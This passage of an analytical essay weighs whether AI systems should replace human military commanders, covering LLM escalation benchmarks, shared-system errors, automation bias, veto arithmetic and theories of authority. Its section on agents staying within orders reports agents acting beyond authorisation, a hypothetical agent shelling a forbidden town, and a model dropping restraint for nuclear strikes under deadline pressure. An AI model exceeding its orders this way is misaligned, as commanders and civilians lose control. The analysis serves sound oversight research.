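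Asking the same question again can change the answer too. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, shuffling the order of the options each time, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked once would see one confident answer and wouldn't know that asking again might change it. Officers might be just as inconsistent, but the study didn't test people.

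These experiments show that it is risky to infer how a system will behave in war from a test with one deadline, one briefing and one run. They don't show that a language model would start a nuclear war, or that a planning system built for a brigade would escalate.

### When every unit makes the same mistake

A test usually compares one system with one commander or staff, but an army might install the same system in every headquarters. Suppose ten units have separate commanders, each with an independent 10% chance of making a serious error in an operation. The chance that all ten err is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten units instead follow a single system with the same error rate, and its errors affect every unit, the chance is 10%.

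| | Ten independent commanders | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of units that fail | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no unit fails | 35% | 90% |
| Chance that five or more fail | 0.16% | 10% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

A test that counted only average errors would miss this difference, because the average is the same. If an operation needs all ten units to succeed, the shared system is much better, because all ten succeed 90% of the time instead of 35%. Separate commanders are much safer if a division can survive losing two or three units but not ten.

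A shared AI system's low error rate may not make up for the risk that all its units fail together. Suppose the force loses 1 point for each failed unit and another 100 if all ten fail, because the front collapses. Ten commanders who each err independently 10% of the time lose 1 point on average. A shared system with error rate p loses 10p + 100p = 110p, so it needs an error rate below about 0.9% to do better. A system that made a third as many errors as the commanders would lose about 3.7 points on average, so it would still be the worse choice for the force as a whole.

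Better coordination could change that result. Ten commanders who decide separately may send two columns down the same road or leave a gap between their units, while a shared system can time one unit's artillery to support another's advance. If coordination saved 3 points per operation, the shared system would outperform the commanders at any error rate below about 3.6%.

Human commanders aren't fully independent of one another either. They have had similar training and may all read the same false intelligence report. A bad order from a division's commander can also endanger all of its units at once. Subordinates who think for themselves offer some protection, because one of them may see that the order no longer makes sense.

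Copies of one model may also disagree, as the repeated answers in the nuclear benchmark show. This makes identical errors less likely, but it also reduces the gain in coordination, since two units could receive incompatible plans. A false sign could still mislead every copy in the same way. An army could install different models in different units, but two models that differ on one kind of decision may still make the same mistake on another. Jensen and colleagues found significant differences between 27 of the 28 pairs of models on questions about escalation, but between none of them on questions about whether a country should acquire nuclear weapons.

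### Whether agents stay within their orders

In 2026, AI developers reported that some of their advanced agents had done things the developers hadn't authorised. A commander can't rely on such an agent to follow her intent within the limits she sets.

Suppose the brigade commander wants a crossing open by dawn and forbids artillery fire on the town. An agent that gives up when it finds the bridge destroyed is of little use to her, but one that shells the town to clear the riverbank has disobeyed her order, even if it opens the crossing. Agents that are better at finding other ways to reach a goal are more useful when a plan fails, but they may also find more ways around limits on what they are allowed to do.

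An exercise may not reveal that an agent will break a limit if obeying it doesn't hurt the agent's chances of winning. GPT-5.2 looked restrained in Payne's games until a deadline meant that restraint would bring defeat. Even then, it kept some limits. It described its nuclear strikes as confined to military targets, and it never chose all-out nuclear war itself. Testers would therefore have to check each limit in situations where breaking it would help the agent win.

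If ten units use copies of the same agent and one copy exceeds its orders, that is a reason to suspect them all. Human officers sometimes exceed their orders too, but a superior can relieve one officer without doubting the others. The risk with agents is greatest under the proposal to let them act on a commander's intent when they can't reach her, because she wouldn't learn that one had exceeded its orders until contact resumed.

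## Whether keeping a human in charge preserves the gain

According to premise 5, an army loses the advantage of AI planning if a human still makes the decisions. US policy is a compromise based on the opposite assumption. The machine recommends and the commander decides, so that the force benefits from the software and still has someone who can stop a bad plan.

Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, doubt the reasoning behind this compromise, which is that people and machines should decide better together than alone because each has abilities the other lacks. A commander who examines every recommendation closely may reject the best ones and delay the rest, while one who approves everything adds nothing. If commanders drift towards either extreme, the compromise becomes slow human command or de facto replacement.

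### Plans a commander would turn down

Human experts would probably have refused to play Move 37, which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, even if an AI had recommended it. Go players don't normally make that kind of move so far from the edge of the board, and AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it. Fan Hui, a European champion who was judging the match, recalled thinking that the move was "just bad", but later said that it made all the stones already on the board work together. Simpson calls this "unpredictable brilliance".

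A commander can refuse a plan that software recommends, unlike the person at the match who had to place each stone where AlphaGo's screen showed. When the software recommends what she would have chosen anyway, she gains little except time. Simpson expects the largest advantage to come from plans that look wasteful or dangerous, which are also the ones she is most likely to reject. Such plans go against the usual principles of war, so she can't use those principles to judge them. In his view, she can only ask how reliable the system is in general. He adds that she would have a duty to follow a system known to do better, which is a claim about authority rather than performance.

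Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, compare the commander's position with that of General William Tecumseh Sherman in 1863, during the American Civil War. Sherman's superior, Ulysses S. Grant, decided to attack Vicksburg from the rear by marching deep into enemy territory without a supply line. Sherman expected disaster but obeyed, and the city fell. Hill and Blair argue that the more creative an AI system's strategy is, the harder it will be to understand. Asking the system for an explanation may not help, because it can produce a plausible story that has little to do with how it computed the plan. The commander must then either act on a plan she doesn't understand or risk losing to an enemy who acts on such plans.

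Sherman understood Grant's plan for Vicksburg but thought it would fail, so the comparison shows that a plan can be surprising without showing that it can be incomprehensible. A staff can also check a plan without knowing how the software found it. For example, if a plan to send a tank into a town depends on the town having no enemy infantry, the staff can send a drone to look. Checking is much harder when there is no time, or when the plan's merit depends on thousands of small probabilities that no single observation could confirm.

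Move 37 and the Vicksburg campaign are also famous because they worked. Surprising plans that failed are less likely to be retold, so these two cases don't show how often a commander should accept a plan that looks wrong to her. A system that is right 90% of the time overall might be right only 60% of the time when it surprises her. Simpson thinks its general reliability is all she has to go on, but armies could measure how reliable its surprising recommendations are by playing out the ones that officers reject in exercises.

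### When a veto helps

Suppose a system recommends good plans in 90 of 100 cases and bad ones in the other 10. The commander rejects 6 of the bad plans but also 9 of the good ones, and half of her 15 substitutes are good. The force ends up with 81 good plans from the system and 7.5 from her, for a total of 88.5. That is slightly fewer than the 90 it would have without her veto, even though she catches most of the system's bad plans.

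The general formula is:

Change in the share of good decisions = s(1 − p)d − (1 − s)pf

Here p is the share of the system's plans that are good, d is the share of bad plans she rejects, f is the share of good plans she rejects, and s is the share of the plans she substitutes that are good. In the example, the change is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1, which is −0.015, or 1.5 fewer good decisions per hundred.

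The formula means that a veto helps only if the commander's substitutes are good more often than the plans she rejects. In the example, 9 of the 15 rejected plans (60%) were good, compared with 50% of her substitutes. She was right that the rejected plans were weaker as a group, since 95% of the plans she accepted were good, but her substitutes were weaker still.

The result changes if she knows something the system doesn't. Suppose an engineer who lives in the town phones to warn her that the flood has damaged the bridge, and this is in no database. Information like this helps her reject the right plans and choose better substitutes:

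| Commander | Bad plans rejected (of 10) | Good plans rejected (of 90) | Good substitutes | Good decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no veto | 0 | 0 | – | 90 |
| Has a veto but no extra information | 6 | 9 | 50% | 88.5 |
| Finds better substitutes | 6 | 9 | 80% | 93 |
| Rejects more accurately | 8 | 3 | 50% | 92.5 |
| Does both | 8 | 3 | 80% | 95.8 |

An advocate of replacement can reply that someone should enter the engineer's warning into the system. That would often work, and the commander would then lose her advantage. Her veto is most valuable when information arrives too late to enter or nobody thinks to enter it. Even without extra information, she may also be able to get a better substitute for a plan she distrusts by asking the system for a different one.

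The better the system, the fewer good plans she can reject before her veto does more harm than good. If 99% of the system's plans were good and she still rejected good and bad plans at the original rates, her veto would lower the total from 99 to about 94. To break even, she could reject no more than about 1 in 165 good plans, compared with 1 in 15 when the system is right 90% of the time.

Counting good and bad decisions ignores how much each one matters. Suppose nine of the ten bad plans would each do 1 point of harm and the tenth, which would destroy the town, would do 20. Without a veto, the total harm is 29 points. If the commander has a 60% chance of catching each bad plan, including the worst, and her own bad plans each do 1 point of harm, the expected total falls to about 19, even though she makes fewer good decisions overall. But if she also rejects a brilliant, unexpected plan that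 would have ended the campaign, that loss may outweigh all the errors she catches. Premise 5 therefore can't be true or false of command in general, because it depends on which plans commanders tend to reject and how much those plans matter.

### The argument from speed

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, makes a bolder case for removing the human. In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), he predicts that AI will control at least the decisive early battles of wars after 2030. He expects any force that keeps humans "in the loop" (approving each action) or "on the loop" (watching and able to intervene) to lose, because thousands of drone swarms and millions of software agents will fight faster than anyone can follow. The commander would state her intent in one order before the fighting began, and software would make the later decisions within it. These could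 include moving forces between regions or abandoning a whole operation.

Lacey bases his forecast on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does every cognitive task at least as well as people. He thinks AI specialised for war would have much the same effect. He accepts that such systems may fail badly in situations outside their training, and he would leave people to decide whether to start a war.

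The argument from speed is strong for some kinds of defence. Simpson imagines a ship's gun system that must hit 1,000 incoming targets in five seconds while an operator holds down a button to approve the shots. The operator has five milliseconds for each target, so she is formally in the loop but can't be deciding anything.

The argument about speed is much weaker for a decision like the brigade's. The commander has roughly 30 hours to open a crossing, and ten minutes spent studying a recommendation is less than 1% of that time. Having a computer choose the route also doesn't make the tanks drive faster. The "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act) is a well-known model of combat decisions that favours speed. *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making* (French and Lindsay, 2022) reports that its critics think it applies to air combat but not to fighting in cities, where a quick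 bad decision can be worse than a slow good one. Delays can still add up. If six headquarters in turn each take ten minutes, the last one acts an hour late.

Lacey's evidence from recent wars doesn't show that people are already too slow. He says AI made it possible to plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. Ten officers sharing the approvals would have about 40 minutes for each strike, though much less during the busiest hours.

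The single order he describes may not give humans much control either. He expects teams of people and AI systems to prepare it, and he expects it to be tens of thousands of pages long. At two minutes a page, a commander would need 83 eight-hour days to read 20,000 pages. If she read only a summary before approving it, software would have made many of her decisions before the war began.

Hill and Gerras predict a more gradual loss of control. Suppose a system sends an officer a recommendation every 20 seconds and he needs two minutes to check each one. After an hour, he has checked 30 of 180. Six officers could keep up if the decisions were unrelated, but in a coordinated attack one late approval can make several others out of date. Hill and Gerras expect officers to cope by approving recommendations in bundles, accepting them without proper checks, or changing the system's settings so that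 fewer decisions reach them. In each case, the machine would be making decisions that the rules still require a human to make.

Their main example is Lavender, an Israeli system that identified people as possible targets in Gaza. They quote an intelligence officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human". However, *What is Human in Judgment?* says that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and attributes the system's results to the confidence level Israeli commanders had accepted. The officer's account may be true of his own work but not of the whole force. It also concerns approving single targets, which is a narrower task than command.

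In an essay for the European Leadership Network, James Johnson uses the term "AI commander" problem for the danger that automated decision systems will in practice become strategic actors, whatever their official role. He imagines a conflict over Taiwan in which Chinese drones lose contact with their headquarters and attack an American aircraft carrier without any human decision. The two sides misread each other's responses, and China eventually detonates a nuclear weapon high above the sea near Hawaii. The scenario shows how a local decision by software could commit a government to war, but not how likely this is. Johnson proposes that people approve the decisions AI systems make, but this would work only if they had time to consider those decisions.

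### How people respond to machine advice

A commander with plenty of time may still defer to the machine. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, can lead people to act on bad advice or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning.

French and Lindsay describe a 1990s flight-simulator study in which participants without a computer aid noticed 97% of the problems. Those with an aid noticed only 59% of the problems it failed to announce, even though the researchers had told them that the aid could be wrong and the other instruments could not. In a small NASA study from 1992, an automated checklist told crews to shut down the less damaged of two engines. Three-quarters of the crews using it did so, compared with a quarter of those using a paper checklist.

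Real incidents are harder to interpret. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to French and Lindsay, the ship's Aegis system misidentified the airliner as a fighter and the crew believed it. *What is Human in Judgment?* says that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected the result. Because the accounts disagree about whether the crew trusted the system too much or too little, the incident is poor evidence of either.

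*What is Human in Judgment?* tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide, from the shape of the wings and tail, whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After most answers, they received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and they could then change their answer. The advice was correct about half the time. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

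On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the trials where it gave advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3% of trials and the public in 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, attitudes to AI and skill at the task. Training may explain the difference, but the cadets also did the task three years after the public, when people knew more about AI.

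The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make needless vetoes much more common than blind trust. That figure probably overstates distrust, because it appears to count everyone who kept their first answer when the advice was correct, including people whose answer was already right. The researchers say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the 516 cadet trials they analysed are about as many as all the easier trials with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524).

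Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The description had almost no effect on the public. It had no connection with accuracy in this experiment, because the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but cadets who respond to such labels will do well only if the army labels its systems honestly and keeps the labels up to date.

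Commanding a brigade also differs greatly from identifying aircraft, because a commander can't check whether a plan will work the way a cadet could check the advice against a picture in seconds. Real systems should also be right much more than half the time, and the researchers cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate. A better system would then raise p in the veto formula but lower d, meaning that commanders would catch a smaller share of its remaining mistakes.

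A war game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025 resembled command more closely, but it is weaker evidence. Wilcox and Metcalf watched a team of officers on a course for theatre army staffs, which plan for a whole region. The organisers discouraged the team from using AI at first, but as soon as the rules allowed it, the officers used an AI system called Donovan to produce a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on their resources. The officers noticed the flaw 30 minutes into the game, and one of them still defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost because of the delay.

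Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the recommendation anchored the team's thinking. That is plausible, but they don't report how a team without AI handled the same problem, and officers can cling to a colleague's bad plan too. The human check did work, because the team found the flaw, but it worked late. A half-hour delay matters far more in a plan for tonight than in one for next month.

### Losing the ability to judge

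A veto also depends on skills that commanders may lose if they seldom use them. French and Lindsay warn of "ethical deskilling", in which officers who no longer weigh military aims against harm become less able to notice when a system is about to act unethically. They point out that the US Naval Academy dropped its required course in navigating by the stars, then restored it after the fleet reported that officers needed the skill as a backup and to recognise when their electronic navigation was wrong.

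Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, base a similar argument on Aristotle. He distinguished technical skill from practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the ability to see what a situation requires and choose well. People acquire practical wisdom by making such choices, just as they become brave by doing brave things. An officer who regularly defers to software therefore becomes worse at judging, even if the software makes each decision more accurate. But Ringquist and Thompson don't want officers to ignore AI, because refusing a useful tool would be imprudent.

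Neither paper measures how much judgment officers lose or how quickly, so their warnings rest on theory and on comparisons with other skills. Even a moderate loss would matter. In the veto example, if the share of good plans among a commander's substitutes fell from 80% to 50%, her veto would go from adding three good decisions per hundred to removing one and a half. The army might not notice, because a commander who rarely overrules the system leaves little evidence of how well she does it.

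Armies would still need people with commanders' skills after removing the veto, because someone would have to take over if the enemy jammed or corrupted the system. This weakens the case an advocate of replacement could make for removing the veto once those skills have faded. Regular exercises without the software would help preserve the skills but leave less time for training with it.

### Ways to keep the human useful

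French and Lindsay propose that AI should only generate options and never offer just one, because a single option becomes "the voice of authority". A list makes a commander choose, but if the software ranks the options, as it did in one of the Air Force's experiments, she may simply take the top one. Even without a ranking, the software determines which plans she sees, and two weak alternatives can make a mediocre plan look good.

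Giving the commander a list of plans also doesn't help her recognise a brilliant one that she couldn't have predicted. Suppose 99 of 100 lists contain at least one good plan, and she picks a good plan from 85% of those 99. She would make about 84 good decisions, fewer than the 90 she would make by following a system whose single recommendation is right 90% of the time. Option generators are therefore most useful when the commander has information the software lacks, or when the options differ mainly in how they trade off soldiers' lives, civilians' lives and time.

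Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that people think a problem through before they consult AI. This gives officers practice and prevents a machine's plan from being the first one they see. In the West Point experiment, every participant gave an answer before receiving advice. That may be one reason they seldom followed wrong advice, so the result might not carry over to software that shows its recommendation first. However, people can become attached to their own first answer. A staff and a system could instead plan separately at the same time and compare results only when both had finished, which would add little delay.

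Hill and Blair propose having several independently developed AI systems check one another before a recommendation reaches the commander. They borrow the idea from artillery, where crews fire only if separate calculations of the aim agree. The commander can have more confidence in a plan when the systems agree, and people investigate why when they don't.

How much this helps depends on whether the systems make the same mistakes. Suppose three systems each judge whether a plan will work and are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1% of cases (0.1³). If half of each system's errors have a cause that affects all three, such as a false intelligence report, all three are wrong in about 5% of cases:

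| | Independent errors | Half of errors share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| All three are right | 73% | 81% |
| All three are wrong | 0.1% | 5% |
| The systems disagree | 27% | 14% |
| Chance that a unanimous judgment is wrong | 0.1% | 6% |

When the systems' errors share a cause, the systems agree more often and so look more trustworthy, even though their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Even if different companies build the three systems, an enemy can fool them all at once if they rely on the same drone footage. Disagreements also take time to resolve. Even in the better case, people would have to examine more than a quarter of the plans, which would bring back the bottleneck that Hill and Gerras describe.

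Two correct calculations of where to aim a gun should match, but two good plans for crossing a river may have nothing in common, so disagreement also isn't necessarily a sign of error in planning, as it is in artillery. If one system found the equivalent of move 37 and the others recommended something ordinary, a rule requiring agreement would block the unusual plan. That plan would have a better chance of reaching the commander if the other systems checked it for flaws instead of having to produce the same one themselves. She would then know that it had survived those checks, but she would still have to decide whether to risk her soldiers on it.

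## Whether deciding better gives a right to command

Premise 6 is that whoever decides better should decide. If the other five premises are true, the system plans better than any brigade commander, it does so in war, and some of the gain is lost when a human keeps the final decision. An advocate of replacement still has to explain why captains and gunners would be bound to obey the system. A sergeant who sees that the colonel's plan will fail can give good advice, but the company isn't obliged to follow his orders.

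### The duty to take the better plan

Simpson argues from what commanders owe their soldiers. People who join a professional army accept high personal risk and must then follow orders. In return, their superiors owe them a duty of care and may expose them only to the risk needed to reach the force's objectives. A commander's core task is to achieve the objective with as little danger as possible to her troops and to civilians. So if an AI system's plan would do this better, and her military knows it would, she has a duty to comply.

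Simpson contrasts a commander's position with a patient's. Bioethicists have objected to medical software such as IBM's Watson for Oncology, even where it might get better results than doctors, because it can weaken patients' trust and take decisions away from them. Simpson accepts that these harms are real. A patient may turn down a treatment because nobody can tell her why the software recommends it. She accepts a worse chance of recovery, but it is her own recovery, so the choice is hers. A commander who rejects a plan for the same reason is choosing for other people. Suppose 20 soldiers would die under the staff's plan and 12 under the system's, with the same chance of success. If she chose the staff's plan because she wanted an explanation, eight more soldiers would die.

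The argument from consent doesn't cover conscripts or the people who live near the bridge, because they never agreed to the risk. This may strengthen Simpson's conclusion, since people who can't refuse a danger have more reason to want it kept low. But it also gives them a stronger claim to be told why they were put in danger.

An explanation can save lives because, like the commander's intent, it helps subordinates adapt when a plan fails. Simpson therefore undervalues explanation by counting it among the "softer" values for which a commander may not accept worse results. A commander may reasonably prefer a plan she understands to a slightly better one she doesn't, because some of the value of understanding a plan will appear only when something goes wrong.

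The philosopher Bradley Strawser defends a related duty, the principle of unnecessary risk (quoted in Olsthoorn, 2022, *Killing from a Safe Distance*). Someone who orders another person to accomplish a good goal must, other things being equal, avoid means that are unjust, make the world worse, or risk the subordinate's life. The risk is acceptable only if it helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means could not. Strawser concludes that armed forces must use drones where they protect aircrew without hindering just action. The Japanese navy violated the principle in the Second World War when it sent volunteer pilots to certain death inside torpedoes for what Olsthoorn calls a rather minimal gain in accuracy.

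Applying the principle to command would mean treating a poor decision-maker like dangerous equipment. But a system that saved soldiers by moving the danger onto the townspeople could fail the principle's requirement of justice. Olsthoorn notes that the 1999 Kosovo war killed about 500 civilians and nobody on NATO's side, and cites a military ethicist who said that aircraft would have bombed more precisely if they had flown lower, at more risk to their crews. The principle also takes the goal as given. As Reeves (2020) points out in *The Ethical Upside to Artificial Intelligence*, how many friendly lives a piece of territory is worth remains an ethical decision for the responsible leader.

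Refusing to use AI can also lead to deaths. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler argues that a commander who chooses a slower or less discriminating human process when a more precise, tightly constrained system is available doesn't stay innocent, because she accepts harm that she could have foreseen and avoided. Philosophers call such situations "dirty hands", because every option leaves the leader with something to answer for. The victims of a refusal are also harder to identify than the people who die when the system gets a plan wrong, because nobody can tell which eight soldiers would have lived under the system's plan. A commander who wants to avoid blame therefore has a motive to refuse even when more people will die as a result.

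Filler limits this by saying that nobody may use a system whose behaviour they can't reliably understand in the situation at hand, and that a simpler, more predictable system can be the better moral choice. Yet he also blames a commander for refusing an AI that Filler himself calls "less proven" than the human process. These two claims are compatible only if some level of proof short of a long record in war is good enough.

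### What a commander would have to know

Simpson's duty raises the same problem. It applies only if the military knows that the system's plan is better. But Simpson also says that when a plan surprises human experts, nobody can know beforehand whether it is less risky than the plans they would have chosen. So the duty seems not to apply in just the cases where he expects the system to help most.

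A track record can fill part of the gap, because the commander doesn't need to know that this particular plan is better. A medical trial that gives each patient either a drug or a placebo can't show how any one patient would have done on the other, but it can show which works better on average. An army could likewise run a long series of exercises and randomly choose whether each operation follows the system's plan or the staff's. If the system's plans clearly did better, the commander would know that following them was the better policy, which is enough to create a duty to follow them.

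This takes a lot of exercises. If the system's plans truly succeeded 90% of the time and the staff's 80%, the number of operations of each kind needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the usual statistical standard, would be:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

An army could stage 400 exercises, but it is unlikely to fight 400 comparable brigade operations before the enemy changes its methods. The surprising plans are also the ones in doubt, and they need a separate track record. If one plan in ten surprises the staff, the army would need about 4,000 planning problems to collect 400 surprising plans.

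More cases won't help if the record is misleading. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies* (Pfaff 2020) describes software that some units in Iraq used to pick the safest convoy routes, based on reports of past attacks. It once recommended a road where an attack then killed American soldiers. Convoys had stopped using the road because it was among the most dangerous in the area. That left no recent attacks to report, so the software rated it as one of the safer roads. This could have happened even if every entry in the database was correct. An officer who had been there long enough might have remembered why convoys avoided the road.

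A good record therefore creates a presumption in favour of the system's plan. That presumption no longer holds when the commander learns something the record doesn't reflect, or when conditions differ too much from those of the tests, and someone has to notice when either happens. Filler would let a commander delegate lethal action to a system only if she could explain the conditions under which it is reliable.

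### A duty to comply needs someone to comply

The duty that Simpson describes falls on commanders. If an army abolished them, nobody would be left to carry it out, so the duty can't by itself be a reason for abolition, and Simpson doesn't present it as one. But he does say that once a commander has confirmed that the system suits the situation, she will have little left to do except accept its recommendations.

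An advocate of replacement could build on that remark by placing the duty on the state. Pfaff holds that states must give the citizens who defend them every advantage at the least possible risk, and that a ban on AI systems, including decision-support systems, could breach this obligation. If so, the state should adopt whichever arrangement puts its soldiers in least danger, and an officer who approves every decision only adds delay and the expense of a salary.

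However, a commander who approves every plan the system proposes gets the same results as the system would alone, apart from the minutes she takes. She gets better results if she rejects only the bad plans, such as one that relies on a road that looks safe because nobody uses it. The state's duty favours abolishing her post only if real commanders reject too many good plans or delay urgent ones. Even then, the state could first try better training, or replace the officers who make these mistakes.

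Airline pilots already have a duty of this kind, and airlines still employ them. When the cockpit's collision-avoidance system signals a climb, pilots must climb even if air traffic control has told them to descend, unless climbing would endanger the aircraft.

### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz connects skill to authority more directly. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. He answers that a legitimate authority serves the people under it by helping them do what they already have reason to do. According to his normal justification thesis, authority is legitimate if people conform better to the reasons that apply to them when they let its orders guide them than when they don't.

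Kirby (2017) sets out two further conditions in *The Service Conception*. Acting well in the matter must be more important than deciding for oneself, which would rule out an authority on whom to marry. The authority must also base its orders on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to its subjects. An order that meets all these conditions replaces the captain's own weighing of those reasons rather than adding one more, and he should stop acting on his private view.

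The thesis seems to favour the system. Suppose a captain acts rightly in 70 situations out of 100 when he relies on his own judgment, in 80 when he follows his brigade commander, and in 90 when he follows the system. He wants to complete the mission, keep his soldiers alive and spare the townspeople, and the system helps him do so more often than the commander does. According to Kirby, Raz's conditions are meant to ensure that authority is justified only when it gives people the best means of conforming to their reasons, and on these figures the system is the best means. The condition about deciding for oneself is no great obstacle either, since that is seldom the point of a company attack. It is less clear whether software makes an "attempt" to weigh anything, though on a generous reading it is enough that the right reasons shape its orders.

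But the figure of 90 assumes that everyone else follows the system too. If the other companies still take their orders from the commander, a captain who obeys the machine will reach the bridge alone at midnight while the artillery fires somewhere else. Much of the value of military orders comes from everyone having the same ones. A more skilful system therefore wouldn't satisfy Raz's thesis until the army had put it in charge, and we can't tell from its skill who has the right to do that.

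Raz also wrote in 2006 that the legitimacy of an authority "must be knowable to its subjects". Kirby shows that Raz's work can support either answer on whether subjects must actually believe that an authority is legitimate. If they must, Simpson's condition returns and is harder to meet, because the captain at the river, as well as the army's testers, would need good grounds for believing that the system deserves obedience. The captain would have difficulty getting those grounds if the test results were secret.

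Other philosophers doubt that good decisions alone can explain political authority. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's thesis doesn't capture when a democratic government is legitimate. Rondel (2012) argues similarly in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that democratic decisions don't get all their authority from being sound. Soldiers, for example, obey the lawful orders of their elected government even if the losing candidates would have governed better.

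### What makes the expert boss

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) calls inferring authority from skill the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which ones they are, but he denies that this knowledge gives them authority over everyone else. He says that even a doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent.

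In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a Cato Unbound debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund considers the missing premise that whoever knows best may make and enforce the law. If that were true, we could settle whether Catholics had a right to rule just by deciding whether they were correct. He proposes instead that expertise can justify authority only if a wide range of reasonable people, including people who are mistaken about what should be done, could accept the claim to expertise. Caplan replies in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is still a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us".

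Caplan's reply is stronger for war than for politics. Officers of every party and religion agree that a plan that leaves tanks without fuel is bad, and good enough tests might convince nearly all reasonable people that a system plans river crossings better than a staff. Reasonable people are much less likely to agree on how many soldiers a commander should risk to save a villager. By Estlund's standard, the system's claim to expertise might become acceptable for part of a commander's work but not the rest.

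Jason Brennan avoids the expert/boss fallacy by starting from incompetence. According to *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he argues that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote. Such an argument can hold that incompetence disqualifies people from power without claiming that expertise entitles anyone to it. Armies already apply this principle when they remove officers who prove unfit. But a commander can be worse than the best available planner without being unfit, and removing a bad commander doesn't settle who or what should take over.

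The available options can also depend on who decides. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique of Estlund's argument, points out that a poor choice from a good set of options may turn out better than the experts' best choice from a worse set. Soldiers might attempt a night assault for a colonel who is going with them but hang back if a program orders it, in which case the program doesn't really have that option. Software could also have options that a human commander lacks, such as timing an attack more precisely than any staff could.

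### The foreign general

Suppose a general from another country's army visits the brigade's headquarters. He has won every campaign he has fought, and everyone present admits that he plans river crossings better than their own commander. They would be foolish not to listen to him, but if he orders the leading company to move, its captain has no duty to obey.

A lawful appointment could give a general the right to command without making him more skilful. In April 1918, the British, French and American governments entrusted the strategic direction of their armies on the Western Front to a French general, Ferdinand Foch. Their agreement left tactics to the national commanders, each of whom could appeal to his own government if he thought one of Foch's orders endangered his army.

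Estlund's theory allows for this. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he explains that his question about bosses isn't rhetorical and that some bosses are legitimate. His model in *Democratic Authority* is the jury. He argues that a proper verdict binds the jailer, within limits, even when it is wrong. It binds him because of the procedure that produced it, which must have some tendency to find the truth. If courts decided cases at random, jailers would have little reason to respect the result.

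A military appointment can work in much the same way. The brigade commander's order to take the bridge binds her captains even if she is mistaken, because a lawful process that screens officers for competence gave her the post. Her skill was a reason to appoint her, and a government that assigned commands by lottery would weaken its officers' claim to obedience. But her authority comes from the appointment, so a more talented major does not have it.

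This account allows a legislature to give a machine's orders legal force. The law already requires drivers to stop at a red light, even though no police officer has decided that they should. A statute could make orders from a named version of a planning system binding, within stated limits, on the soldiers who receive them. In the United States, such a statute would have to override the Army's doctrine that command belongs to an individual.

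But a driver who stops at a traffic light is obeying the law. The light holds no office and only signals when the law requires him to stop. Soldiers under such a statute would likewise be obeying the legislature, while the system filled in the details of a standing order that people had given. This would still be replacement, because no human would decide anything between the system's choice and the order. But the right to command would belong to the people who passed the law. They would have that right because of how they came to office, and the system's skill would only be their reason for passing the law.

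### What civilian control would consist in

Elected civilians control an army partly by setting its aims, limits and budget, and partly by dealing with its generals. A defence minister can ask a general what a plan is for, listen to his doubts, overrule him and, if necessary, dismiss him. If an AI system replaced the general, the minister could still set aims and limits, but would have to state them much more exactly. Civilians' only other means of control would be to approve versions of the system, examine its records and switch it off.

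Control might become tighter in one respect, because a system that stayed within its orders would never lead a coup or quietly ignore a policy. But officers who refuse orders can also protect a constitution. A president who wants the army to close the legislature needs thousands of people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If the president alone could instruct the system, abolishing commanders would remove many of the people who could refuse. The statute would therefore have to specify which civilians control the system, and perhaps require several of them to agree before it could carry out certain orders.

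Some control would also pass to people outside the chain of command. An engineer who changed how the system weighs delay against casualties would change the orders of every brigade that uses it, although no minister had appointed him to command. To keep control, a government would need a named official to approve each software update, somewhat as one approves the appointment of a general.

The power to dismiss a commander also depends on having a replacement. A minister could switch the AI system off only if the army still had trained officers to take over, and the army would need those same officers in case of jamming.

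Even a perfect appointment would settle only whom the country's own soldiers should obey. The people in the town across the river never voted for the legislature, and its statute doesn't justify to them letting a machine choose a plan that will kill some of them.

### Killing for the right reasons

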